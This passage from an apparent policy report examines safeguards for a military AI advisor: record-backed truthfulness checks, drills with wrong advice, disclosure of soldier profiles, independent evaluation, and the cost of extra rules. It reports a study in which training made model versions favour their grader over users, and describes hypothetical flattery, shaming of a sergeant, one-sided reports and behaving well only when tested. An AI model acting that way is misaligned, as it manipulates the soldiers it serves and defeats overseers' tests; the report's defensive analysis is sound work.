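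A truthfulness constraint is harder to apply to a language model than to the Arizona State planner, which could compare each statement with its own explicit model. The platoon's advisor has no explicit model to check against. Designers could instead require every factual claim to point to a record, and have separate software block any message without one. The software would block the false all-clear because there is no record of a search. It could also make mistakes, for example by accepting a record of a search in the east wing of a different building, so someone would have to test it too.

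Reliance drills that use deliberately wrong advice, as Hunter and colleagues propose, test the soldiers more than the machine. Trainers would have to mix in plenty of correct advice, because otherwise a platoon that ignored everything would get a perfect score. They would also need many trials. If soldiers follow 3 out of 10 wrong messages, the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent. With 30 out of 100, the range narrows to about 21 to 40 percent, so pooling results from several platoons makes sense.

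Such tests involve deceiving soldiers, if only briefly. Trainers could warn them that some advice in the exercise will be wrong. That would be more honest, but it would put them on guard, so they would do better in the test than on an ordinary patrol.

Disclosing profiles would let the sergeant see that his describes him as responsive to shame. He could then object, or at least recognize the next message that uses shame to influence him. Disclosure may also weaken that influence, since people in the British chatbot experiment who saw the instructions behind a persuasive chatbot were only about half as influenced by it. The Privacy Act of 1974 already lets Americans see many federal records filed under their names, but it probably would not cover an inference about the sergeant that the language model generates during a mission and never files. Disclosure also creates a security risk, because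 an enemy who captured his device might learn how to put pressure on him.

Independent evaluators could test the advisor before anyone fields it. ASIST set a useful precedent by barring the team that graded the agents from building them. Replaying one mission with different profiles could expose the shaming message. Evaluators could also put a family in the drone video and check whether the report mentions them. They could repeat the tests after every update, since DARPA's guide proposes comparing the behavior of successive versions. The same guide warns that automatically written explanations may be fluent but unfaithful and create dangerous over-trust, so evaluators should not rely only on asking the advisor why it sent a message.

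### An advisor that learns to please its grader

Training can undermine these safeguards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its behavior, teaches models to please whatever grades them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

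The result means that the choice of grader matters for the platoon. If soldiers' ratings determine the reward, the advisor may learn to flatter them. If the reward is the share of its advice that soldiers follow, it may learn to shame sergeants into following it. If the reward comes from an automatic check for false statements, it may learn to write reports that are true but one-sided.

The experiment does not show that a fielded advisor would behave this way, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately created the conflict between grader and user, and a fielded advisor would probably have had some safety training. But the tendency grew during ordinary capability training, so a supplier could strengthen it without wanting a manipulative product.

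DARPA's guide says that capable agents can game an evaluation once they learn they are in a test environment, which limits how far anyone can rely on tests. An advisor trained to satisfy evaluators might mention the family only when the mission looked like an exercise. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training and by replaying real missions from the logs. Neither method is certain to work, and a model may still recognize a replay.

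### What extra rules would cost

The White House blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the military's use of AI. CSIS argues that indefinite caution is "not a neutral posture", because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. CSIS also notes that current methods need many people. The rescue of two airmen shot down over Iran in April 2026 involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, and a single strike by a small piloted drone can take three to six people. If an advisor could help a search party find the wounded sooner, waiting a year for approval would also lead to deaths.

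This is a strong argument against rules that make soldiers wait during a mission. If the lieutenant had to confirm 30 messages an hour at 20 seconds each, he would lose ten minutes of every hour. He might soon confirm them without reading them, and the rule would then delay him without protecting anyone.

The need for speed is a weaker argument against the other safeguards. Keeping a log takes none of the lieutenant's time. Tests with wrong advice take place in training, and independent evaluation happens mostly before fielding, although it could delay an urgent update. CSIS itself recommends including such software in exercises from the start and systematically analyzing its performance after each mission. Much of the evidence inspectors need would therefore come from work that advocates of speed already want.

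The truthfulness constraint is the most likely to cause delays in an emergency, because the advisor will sometimes have a good guess and no record to support it. A well-written rule would let the advisor share the guess. For example, the advisor could tell the medic that the east wing is probably empty, as long as it added that nobody had searched it.
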